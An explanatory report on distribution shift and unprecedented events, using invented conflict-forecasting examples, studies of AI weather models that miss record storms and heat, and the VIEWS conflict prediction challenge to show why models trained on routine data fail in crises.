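# Distribution Shift and Unprecedented Events in Crisis Analysis

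## What is distribution shift, and when is an event unprecedented?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a statistical model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can arise wherever people judge new cases by old ones, such as when hospitals use software to read X-rays, banks price loans, or weather services make forecasts. The problem is especially awkward in crisis and intelligence analysis. Governments and aid agencies use models to estimate the chance of a war or a coup. Analysts most need help from these models in turbulent months, but the training data comes mostly from quiet ones.

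In this section, a model is a rule that turns inputs into a probability. Fitting it to past cases with known inputs and outcomes gives an estimate of P(outcome | inputs), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. In a crude example with invented numbers, the only input is whether a state has massed troops on a border this month, and the outcome is whether it attacks across that border next month. The record covers 10,000 border-months (a border-month is one border watched for one month). Attacks followed 100 of them. Troops had massed in 80 of those 100 months, but also in 495 of the 9,900 months that no attack followed, mostly for exercises. The model's estimate of the chance of attack is therefore 80 in 575, or about 14%, when troops have massed, and 20 in 9,425, or about 0.2%, when they have not.

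A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a stated population and period. Here it is 1% per border-month, or roughly 11% per border-year if the months are independent. With a base rate this low, accuracy is a poor measure of performance, because a rule that always predicts "no attack" is right in 99 of every 100 border-months.

The 14% applies to future cases only if they come from the same process as the old ones. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) states this condition formally. A model's average error on a large enough record approximates its error on new cases when inputs and outcomes have the same joint distribution in training and in use, but not when the distributions differ.

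### Covariate, label and concept shift

In **covariate shift**, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, writes this as a change in P(X) with P(Y | X) constant, where X is the inputs and Y is the outcome. Suppose new railways make armies easier to move, so that massings become more frequent, but each is as likely to end in an attack as before. The 14% figure is still right, but a less crude model could go wrong. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) warns that a rule fitted to finite data may be a simple one that works where inputs used to be common and fails where they are common now. A model that uses troop numbers as its input, and learned from build-ups of 10,000 to 30,000, might be badly off at 150,000 even though the true relation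 has not changed.

**Label shift** is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs each outcome produces, P(X | Y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a pneumonia detector trained on patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. In January it suddenly flags 5%. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but a given cough is now much more likely to be pneumonia, so a detector trained under the old rate will tend to underestimate the chance of pneumonia. In the border example, suppose a more warlike decade brings ten times as many attacks. Attackers still mass troops beforehand 80% of the time, and states with no plan to attack still do so in 5% of months. There are now 1,250 massings per 10,000 border-months, and 800 of them end in an attack, so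 the true chance of attack after a massing is 64%, but the model still gives 14%.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose governments discover that massing troops wins concessions, and begin to bluff. Attacks are as rare as before, but there are now 1,170 bluffs and exercises, so the chance of attack after a massing falls to about 6%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) reserves the term for cases where the distribution of inputs stays the same, whereas Tamang and colleagues allow the inputs to change too and include the appearance of outcomes absent from the training data. Label shift also changed P(attack | massing), from 14% to 64%, but that change follows from the new base rate alone, and anyone who knew the new rate could calculate it with Bayes' rule. "Concept shift" is therefore most useful as a name for changes that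 a new base rate can't explain.

| What has changed | Massings per 10,000 border-months | Attacks that follow them | Chance of attack after a massing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the training record) | 575 | 80 | 14% |
| Covariate shift: cheaper transport | 1,250 | 174 | 14% |
| Label shift: more wars | 1,250 | 800 | 64% |
| Concept shift: bluffing | 1,250 | 80 | 6% |

In each of the last three rows, an analyst who has not yet seen any outcomes observes that massings have more than doubled. Depending on the row, the right response is to leave the estimate alone, raise it more than fourfold, or halve it, and the analyst cannot tell which from the inputs. Lipton and colleagues make the general point that correcting a model from unlabelled data is impossible without some assumption about how the joint distribution changed.

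That assumption has to come from knowledge of causes. Covariate shift suits problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift suits those where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The border example doesn't fit neatly into either category. A decision to attack produces the build-up, which suggests label shift, but a build-up can also frighten the neighbour into mobilising and so help cause the war. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, notes criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow an assumption for common tasks, and studies a type of shift that arises when one follows the other. In a real crisis, armies move more often and also fight more often, which is probably closer to this combined shift.

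### Calibration, ranking and prediction intervals

Whether a shift ruins a forecast depends on what the user wanted from it. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the months to which a model gives a 10% chance of attack, one in ten should precede an attack. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A model that gave every border 1% every month would be perfectly calibrated on the record above, but its forecasts would not help anyone distinguish riskier borders or months. Calibration is also relative to a particular distribution, and Moreo points out that a model is unlikely to stay calibrated on another.

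Ranking ability is measured separately, usually by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of attack months caught against the share of quiet months wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack month gets a higher score than a randomly chosen quiet month, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The border model scores a fairly high 0.875, but six of every seven massings it flags are not followed by an attack.

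The AUC can stay high when the stated probabilities are badly wrong. Under the label shift in the table, the AUC stays at 0.875 because attackers and non-attackers behave as they did before, but the stated 14% is off by fifty percentage points. Under bluffing, the AUC falls only to 0.84, although the chance of attack after a massing has more than halved. A good AUC, even on fresh data, therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

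For quantities such as next month's battle deaths, a forecaster can give a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated frequency. If a model issues a hundred 90% intervals, such as "between 0 and 40 deaths", about ninety should contain the true number. If only sixty do, the intervals are too narrow. An interval can also be too wide to be useful, such as "between zero and a million deaths", even though it would almost always contain the true number.

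### Outliers and out-of-distribution inputs

Distribution shift is a property of whole datasets, but an analyst often faces a single strange case and wants to know whether it comes from the same process as the model's training data. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some of the literature uses "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) interchangeably, though they mean different things. An outlier is an observation far from most others in a dataset, whether or not it comes from the same process. An OOD input comes from a different process than the one that produced the training data. In the survey's example of a dataset of horses, a Falabella, which is a very small breed, is an outlier, while a zebra is OOD.

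Outliers and distribution shift can occur separately. A state that holds its largest exercise in twenty years, on the same schedule and for the same reasons as always, produces an outlier that is not out of distribution (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point more generally, noting that an unusual input may come from a sparse region of the training distribution. Conversely, a build-up of 20,000 troops that is average for its border is OOD if half the tanks are inflatable and the government has staged the scene for satellites, because the process behind the count is new.

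Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on where it came from, and its value does not always reveal that. Experiments have shown this with images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models to estimate how probable an image is, using small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models rated the house numbers as more probable than the kind of picture they were trained on. In one test, the house numbers scored 2.39 bits per dimension, against 3.46 for new photographs of animals and vehicles, where lower means more probable. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so the difference was not caused by a few unusual images.

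### Three grades of "unprecedented"

People call an event unprecedented in at least three senses, and each causes a different problem for a model. Some events are rare but on record, so the model's estimate is shaky because it has few cases to learn from. Others are larger than anything on record, so the model has to extrapolate, and its answer depends on the modeller's choice of curve, which could not be checked against data in that range. Still others are of a kind not on record. A dataset of wars coded before anyone fought with drones has no column for drones, and a model whose possible outcomes are "attack" and "no attack" cannot assign a probability to a naval quarantine.

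The last two grades share a mathematical problem. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that when new inputs fall where the training distribution had zero probability, P(Y | X) is not well defined there from the training side, so nobody can measure how far it has shifted. This applies to both the army of 150,000 and the drone. In practice, extrapolating to the large army is risky but possible because it lies further along a scale the model already uses, while a new kind of event like the drone has no such scale.

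Which grade applies to an event depends on how far back the record goes. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the archives, as reported in Meteorological Technology International's *Researchers combine methodologies to better predict unprecedented weather*. June 1846 in Durham was significantly hotter than any modern June there, and September 1774 in Oxford was wetter than any month in the 250 years since. If Durham had another June as hot as 1846, it would be unprecedented in a record that covered only modern years, but only rare in one that included 1846.

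Whether an event is unprecedented also depends on how it is described. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was the first European war of its size since 1945, but many other attacks have followed a buildup of troops, including Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. The invasion would have been an ordinary case for the crude border model. *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, which draws its advice from the habits of the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments, says that "uniqueness is a matter of degree" and recommends looking for comparison classes even for events that seem to have none. Choosing which class to use is also difficult.

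But redescription is probably more limited in politics than in weather. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a study from two security research bodies in the United States and Britain, contrasts cyclones with geopolitical crises. A cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, which meteorologists know a great deal about. Rare political events have less linear causes and much less historical data. Forecasters can therefore usually extrapolate from ordinary storms to an extreme one, whereas a political crisis is more likely to involve something that no existing variable describes.

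### What strategic warning asks of a model

Strategic warning is notice to decision-makers that a major threat or change is developing, early enough for deterrence, diplomacy or defence. A correct forecast that arrives when the shelling starts is worth little. Forecasts with longer lead times tend to be less precise. Among the tools that Balakrishnan and colleagues surveyed, political instability scores forecast risk years ahead, but policymakers often already know the results, such as that Niger is more likely to be unstable than Denmark. Models that predict where an event will happen work only days or weeks ahead. Massed troops, the border model's only input, are also a late sign.

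The stated probability itself also matters for warning. A minister deciding whether to evacuate an embassy needs to know whether the risk is 6% or 64%, which a ranking of borders from most to least dangerous does not provide.

Some of the experts whom Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed went further and described the goal as telling policymakers that the strategic landscape has changed, rather than predicting the time and place of one event. In statistical terms, such a change is a distribution shift. If governments have become more willing to attack, the minister needs to know about the rise from 14% to 64%, but a model fitted to the old record will keep producing 14% unless it is updated.

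## Why do models trained on routine data fail in a crisis?

A model can fit nearly every month on record and still fail in a crisis, for four main reasons. Data from calm periods dominate the fit, relations between inputs and outcomes change, the model has to extrapolate beyond its training data, and the inputs stop measuring what they used to. A crisis often involves several of these problems at once. Weather forecasting provides the cleanest evidence on extrapolation, because researchers can retrain a model without the worst storms and then test it on those storms.

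### Calm months dominate the fit

Most models that output probabilities are trained to minimise their total log loss over past cases. The log loss for each case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. It is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 5.3 if it was 0.5%.

An invented record of 10,000 country-months contains 50 onsets, each the start of armed conflict in a country that had none in the preceding period. One candidate model predicts the base rate, a 0.5% chance of an onset, for every month. Another predicts 50% for each month with an onset and 3% for each month without one.

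| Forecast | Loss on 50 onsets | Loss on 9,950 calm months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% every month | 265 | 50 | 315 |
| 50% before onsets, 3% otherwise | 35 | 303 | 338 |

Training favors the flat forecast, which gives every month the same probability, over one that ranks every onset above every calm month and so has a perfect AUC. Raising the forecast for a calm month from 0.5% to 3% adds only about 0.025 to the loss, but over 9,950 calm months the total increase outweighs a large improvement on the 50 onsets.

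Log loss is working correctly here. The rival's probabilities are far too high, adding up to about 324 onsets in a record that had 50. A modeller who noticed how cleanly they separate the two groups could rescale them into a perfect forecast, but real warning signs never separate the groups that cleanly. A more realistic difficulty is that the model has only 50 onsets to learn from, and they are not all alike. Suppose three of them followed a mutiny in the capital's garrison, and no calm month did. Learning this pattern perfectly would reduce the model's total loss by about 16, or 5%. Modellers usually penalise complexity so that a model does not fit noise, and the penalty may outweigh so small an improvement.

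One remedy is to give each onset more weight in training. With a weight of ten, the flat forecast has a loss of about 2,700 and its rival about 650, so training now favors the rival. The resulting probabilities are too high, and someone has to scale them down before a minister can use them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that weighting can improve the learning of rare events in the training data but doesn't help with events that are absent from it.

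Models that forecast quantities have a similar problem. Many minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the mean of the possible outcomes (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*). If next month has a 90% chance of 100 battle deaths and a 10% chance of 5,000, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 590, which is too high for the likely outcome and far too low for the disaster.

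### Relations learned in calm periods change

Better weighting does not help when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, which the previous section called concept shift. Crises are especially likely to cause concept shift because many patterns in calm periods hold only as long as some institution maintains them.

Suppose a country's record contains 200 sharp rises in the price of grain, and riots followed only four of them. A model fitted to this record gives a 2% chance of riots after a price rise. The figure is low because the government subsidised bread every time. Adding the subsidy to the model as an input would not help, since the model cannot estimate the effect of something that never varied. Then the treasury runs out of money, so when prices rise as they did before, there is no subsidy, and the chance of riots might be 30%. Another twenty calm years of data would only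 have narrowed the margin of error around the 2% estimate.

Tamang and colleagues describe a related weakness. Models often rely on features that happen to accompany an outcome in the training data but have no stable connection with it. In an example they give from outside politics, models that predict electricity demand from the time of use, temperature and humidity fail when the climate changes or people adopt renewable energy.

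### Models extrapolate badly

Sometimes the true relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same in a crisis, but the inputs fall outside the range of the training data, where a model's output depends mostly on its mathematical form.

A decision tree sorts past cases into groups using a series of questions, such as whether there are more than 25,000 troops on the border. Its forecast for a new case is the share of past cases in the same group that ended in an attack. Suppose the largest build-ups on record were between 25,000 and 30,000 troops, and attacks followed 22% of them. The tree would also give a 22% chance of attack for a build-up of 150,000, because none of its questions separates that case from the smaller ones. A random forest, which averages many trees, has the same limitation.

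A logistic regression makes the log-odds of an attack a straight-line function of the inputs. In an invented example where the log-odds are −4 plus 0.1 for every thousand troops, the probability of an attack is about 5% at 10,000 troops and 27% at 30,000, close to what a tree might give over the same range. At 150,000 troops, it is 99.998%. We cannot tell from the record whether the tree's 22% or the regression's 99.998% is closer to the truth, because both models fit the record about equally well.

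Neural networks tend to behave like the logistic regression. Many of them use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. These units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the network applies a different linear formula in each. An input that moves in a straight line away from the training data eventually enters a last region, where the formula stops changing. The gap between the network's raw scores for "attack" and "no attack" then grows in proportion to the distance, and the step that converts scores into probabilities pushes the answer towards 0% or 100%. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that this happens in almost every direction. The high confidence comes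 from the slope of the formula in the last region, which the data may have barely constrained, so a network could be just as confident that an army of 150,000 will not attack.

### The inputs break

A war can also change what a model's inputs measure. Suppose a province has 100 violent incidents in an ordinary month, and local journalists and aid workers report 60 of them to a database. Then fighting breaks out and the number of incidents rises to 300, but the phone network fails and most of the reporters flee, so only 15% of incidents reach the database. It now shows 45 incidents, a quarter fewer than before, even though actual violence has tripled. A model that uses this count as an input will lower its estimate of the danger. If the software fills missing reports with zeros, the database would show no violence at all during a total blackout.

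Tamang and colleagues list a change in the measurement system as one cause of distribution shift. In intelligence work, there may be no measurement system in the first place. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that the American and British services may collect no data in some regions where a conflict could escalate badly, and that hardly anyone systematically gathers data on what stabilises a country after a crisis.

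Even weather data, which comes from thousands of instruments and is rarely disrupted by fighting, becomes less reliable at the extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two standard estimates of the weather in 2022, ERA5 and the operational analysis of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both, although many of the others were close to each other in place and time. The operational analysis included 65% of ERA5's cases of moderately hot weather, but only 51% of its cases of record heat.

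### What theory guarantees

Learning theory gives a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one distribution to another. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Let S be the distribution behind the training record and T the distribution in the crisis. Let h be a classifier that answers "attack" or "no attack", chosen from a set H of classifiers that the modeller is willing to consider, and let ε(h) be the share of cases it gets wrong. Then

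ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A model's error in a crisis is at most the sum of its error on routine data, a measure of how far the inputs have shifted, and a term for how much the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

The distance d depends on H. Half of d is the largest gap, for any pair of classifiers in H, between the rate at which the two disagree with each other under S and the rate under T, so it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error on S and T that any single classifier in H could achieve.

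The proof compares h with h\*, the classifier that achieves λ. In the crisis, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher in the crisis than on routine data. On routine data, one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these steps gives the bound.

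If a classifier has 1% error on the record, ½ d is 3% and λ is 2%, the bound guarantees an error of at most 6% in the crisis. But if attacks happen in 1% of months, a classifier that misses every attack can still meet that bound. When the divergence is large, the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose no past build-up exceeded 30,000 troops and every build-up in the crisis exceeds 100,000. A rule that predicts an attack above 100,000 troops and a rule that never predicts one agree on every case in the record and disagree on every case in the crisis, so ½ d equals 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%.

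A small divergence d does not guarantee accurate predictions either, because under concept shift λ can be large even when d is zero. Analysts can estimate d from the inputs alone, but λ depends on outcomes in the crisis, which they do not yet know. Adapting the model to new conditions does not remove the problem. Domain adaptation, as Tamang and colleagues describe it, assumes that the new inputs overlap with the old ones and that the modeller already has a supply of new inputs to train on. Both assumptions may fail in the first days of an unprecedented crisis.

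Still, the bound is only an upper limit. A model may do well even when the divergence is large, but without a theoretical guarantee, researchers have to run an experiment to find out.

### An AI weather model without strong storms

Sun and colleagues ran an experiment with FourCastNet, an AI weather model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, then uses each prediction as the input for the next. The model contains no physical equations and learns only from past weather, here ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

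The researchers trained the model on five versions of this record. The first was the full record. The second left out every sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which removed a quarter of the data. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this threshold roughly corresponds to Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale. The third was a control that kept all the strong storms but left out the same amount of data at random, so that a smaller training set could not explain any difference. The fourth left out only the strong storms in the Western Pacific, and the fifth only those in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each version from different random starting points, 25 in all.

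The test covered the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5 (a pressure below 970 hPa). Each model made 51 forecasts per storm, each from slightly different starting conditions.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day. Almost all forecasts of Lee from the models trained on the full record or on the control reached Category 5, though about a day late. In every forecast from the models trained without strong storms, Lee first weakened and then stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days. The results were similar for the other storms. When the researchers started the models trained without strong storms from a storm that had already passed the 988 hPa threshold, the models forecast that it would weaken, back towards the range of their training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was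 about to break down.

Nothing in the output indicated a problem. The forecasts described a plausible Category 3 storm, and a coastal authority would have prepared for one. The usual tests would not have revealed the weakness either, because the models trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and storm tracks. Sun and colleagues say the track forecasts were good because large-scale background winds steer storms, and those winds are not rare.

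The models trained without strong storms from just one basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, did much better. They predicted that every test storm in that basin would intensify, many of them to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they matched the models trained on the full record. So FourCastNet could apply what it had learned from strong storms in one ocean to those in another, though usually with some loss of accuracy.

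This kind of transfer had a limit. The models trained without strong tropical storms had still trained on many storms with very low pressure, which are common in the middle latitudes, but this did not help them. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from a different process than tropical storms, and their winds rise much less steeply as the pressure falls.

The experiment is strong evidence about FourCastNet and this hazard, but weaker evidence about AI weather models in general. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it took little compute to train. They expect newer models that learn in the same way to share its difficulty, but did not test any. They also checked whether the model failed because it had not learned the relevant physics. Wind and pressure near the centre of a storm did not balance as they should, but this imbalance was about as pronounced in the models trained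 on the full record, which forecast the storms fairly well. The lack of strong storms in the training data is therefore the likelier cause.

### The dispute over weather records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models without removing anything from their training data. They collected the cases in 2020 in which a place on land broke its record for the calendar month, with records going back to 1979. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model.

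The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times, with its largest advantage in forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. A forecast that could never exceed the old record would produce this pattern, since its error would equal the margin, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the models have a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

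Wessel and colleagues replied that the comparison was unfair. The AI models are trained to minimise squared error, so each of their forecasts estimates the mean and will understate extremes. HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, which may overshoot or undershoot. Selecting only cases in which a record was broken favours forecasts that run high, because their false alarms do not count, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues were aware of it and also used measures that penalise false alarms, on which HRES still scored better.

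Another study, by Biegert and colleagues, who include the lead author of the study that Wessel and colleagues criticise, suggests that both sides are partly right. It compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, on record-breaking weather in 2022. HRES tended to score better when only the cases in which a record fell were counted, whereas the AI models generally scored better on measures that cover all cases but give more weight to extremes. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, and HRES mostly by raising false alarms. The difference in scores came mainly from poor calibration, and much less from differences in the ability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones.

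Wessel and colleagues used ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the outcome is, to avoid comparing a mean with a single run. They compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The AI ensembles were 21% and 24% better at forecasting records three days ahead on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of probabilities. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. But a simple statistical correction, fitted to earlier forecasts, reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%. Much of its problem seems to have been a systematic error in the centre and spread of its forecasts, which past data were enough to fix.

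These results weaken the claim that AI models cannot forecast records, but they do not overturn the cyclone experiment, and Wessel and colleagues say their findings do not rule out limits to extrapolation. The AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one when weather stations were the reference, but about half of the records at those stations were hotter than every AI forecast. This advantage became inconsistent when ERA5 was the reference. The study also covers only one year and one variable.

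The two findings are also easier to reconcile because an event that breaks a local record may resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, but a temperature that is unprecedented in London is ordinary in Baghdad, and the AI models train on data from both cities. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that an event without precedent in one region may have occurred elsewhere in the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 as a possible example. The models trained without strong tropical storms had no such examples from any region, so their failure is probably the better guide to events that are new to the whole record, while the heat results are more useful for events that are new only to a particular place.

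More recent work on cyclones fits this reading. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on the storms of 2025. The best, FGN, gave more accurate probabilities for a storm's position than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and ECMWF's ensemble came closer. Position is also harder to forecast when the track is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

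### Do rare storms merely extend ordinary ones?

Balakrishnan and colleagues contrast weather with politics by using the view that cyclones are merely an extension of ordinary storms. That view comes from a single anonymous interview with an academic in October 2024.

The same physical laws govern weak and strong storms, and small changes can turn one into the other. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for slight changes in the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They found changes that sent Fiona west along a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and gave it a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

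A model trained on ordinary storms does not necessarily learn how stronger ones behave. A physics-based model can follow a storm past any record because its equations still apply there. FourCastNet had to extrapolate from examples of weak storms, and it failed, even with 37 years of global data at six-hour intervals. There is therefore little reason to expect a model trained on border skirmishes to extrapolate to a major war, where the data are far thinner and there are weaker grounds for assuming that large events follow the same patterns as small ones.

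The transfer between oceans suggests that a better strategy is to look for the same kind of event elsewhere. A model for a country that has never had a civil war might use data from countries that have. But it is hard to know which cases are of the same kind. Examples of very low pressure in the middle latitudes looked relevant to tropical storms but did not help, and two armies of 100,000 on different borders may have equally little in common. Meteorologists could explain the mismatch because they know what drives each type of storm, but conflict researchers have no comparable theory for deciding which wars are alike.

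## How well do conflict forecasts foresee new wars?

Conflict forecasts are fairly good at predicting where existing violence will continue, but most give little warning of war in a country that has been at peace. Researchers in Oslo and Uppsala run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which publishes forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. Its users include the British, German and Canadian governments, according to *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). PRIO rarely learns how they use the forecasts, because the subject is politically sensitive.

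### Mostly zeros and a few enormous values

*Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2025) uses data on monthly deaths in each country from 2000 to 2022, counting only conflicts in which at least one side was a state. About 86.7% of these country-months had no deaths, and the deadliest 1% accounted for nearly 75% of all deaths.

As an illustration in round numbers, suppose 1,000 country-months include 100,000 deaths. No one dies in 867 of those months, while 10 months account for nearly 75,000 deaths and the other 123 for about 25,000. The average is 100 deaths a month, but almost none of the months have a death toll close to that.

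Zeros are even more common when the map is divided into smaller areas. VIEWS also divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 grid cells, each about 55 kilometres across near the equator. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) trained models on these cells and found that fewer than 0.4% of the cells had any deaths in an average month.

A single best guess is of little use with data like these, because an expected value of 1.2 deaths could mean an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two, or a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 120. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, add that severe tension can last a long time before turning violent, so the best single guess for a tense but peaceful country tends to be close to zero. They therefore want forecasters to give a probability for each possible death toll,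 including unlikely but very high ones.

### The hard problem

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem". Violence tends to recur, so a country's recent past is usually the best guide to its next few months. Forecasters lack that guide for a hard onset, which is the start of armed conflict in a country without a recent history of violence. Hard onsets are also rare, with a baseline risk below 1%.

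A forecast can score well across all countries while failing completely to predict new violence. Take 10,000 country-months, of which 1,330 have deaths, roughly the share that Randahl and colleagues found. Suppose that violence continues from the previous month in 1,280 of these, starts in the other 50, and stops in 50 of the months without deaths. A rule that predicts a repeat of the previous month is right 9,900 times and has an AUC of 0.98, yet it misses all 50 months in which violence starts. It makes the same prediction for every country that had no deaths the month before, so its AUC among those countries is 0.5, no better than guessing.

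Mueller, Rauh and their colleagues search newspapers for warning signs that death counts don't contain. Their system, ConflictForecast, summarises more than six million articles with a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. The model represents a topic as a set of word probabilities and an article as a mixture of topics. Without any topics labelled in advance, the algorithm searches for the 15 topics, and the mixture for each article, that best account for the words in the archive. Words that tend to appear in the same articles, perhaps "troops", "border" and "ministry", get high probabilities in the same topic.

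A random forest then predicts the number of deaths in a country from its conflict history and the share of news about it that belongs to each topic. To turn this prediction into a range of possible tolls, the researchers draw samples from a Tweedie distribution, which allows for both exact zeros and large positive values.

News topics might help with hard onsets because they can change while the death count is still zero. But the forest has few hard onsets to learn from, and even a useful signal would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the risk of a hard onset is 0.5% a month, and the forest flags 60% of the months before one and 5% of all others. In 10,000 country-months, it would flag 30 of the 50 months before an onset and about 498 others, so about 6% of its warnings would be followed by a war. That is more than ten times the baseline risk, which might justify assigning another analyst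 to the country, but probably not evacuating an embassy.

An earlier VIEWS competition asked teams to predict changes in the number of deaths. Hegre and colleagues report that even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places. On common measures of accuracy, most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change.

### The VIEWS Prediction Challenge

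In the next competition, teams had to give probabilities. Thirteen teams submitted 24 contributions, which used data up to April 2024 to forecast the number of deaths in state-based conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Teams could cover every country, the grid cells of Africa and the Middle East, or both. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October. Each forecast consisted of 15 to 1,000 sampled death tolls. If 50 of 1,000 samples were above 100, the forecast gave a 5% chance of more than 100 deaths.

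The organisers compared the teams with some deliberately simple benchmarks:

- **Zero** predicts no deaths anywhere.
- **Last month** predicts that the latest observed toll will continue, with a little random variation.
- **Conflictology** uses a country's tolls from the past 12 months as its 12 possible outcomes. A version for grid cells adds the tolls of neighbouring cells.
- **World history** draws at random from the tolls of all countries over the past 20 years, so it gives every country the same forecast.

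The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and y is the actual toll, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least the actual toll and 0 otherwise. A forecast that puts all its probability on the actual toll scores 0, and the score rises as probability lies further from the toll. The organisers also used an ignorance score and an interval score. The ignorance score depends on the probability the forecast gave to the range that contained the actual toll. The interval score adds the width of the forecast's 90% prediction interval to a penalty of 20 points for every death by which the actual toll fell outside it.

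These are sensible scores, but they give little reward for warning of an unlikely war. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a war that would kill 100 people next month, and otherwise no one will die. A forecaster who knows this and reports it gets a CRPS of 1 if peace holds and 81 if war breaks out, an average of 9. A forecaster who always predicts zero scores 0 or 100, an average of 10. With a 1% chance of war, the averages are 0.99 and 1, so knowing the exact probability improves the expected score by only 1%.

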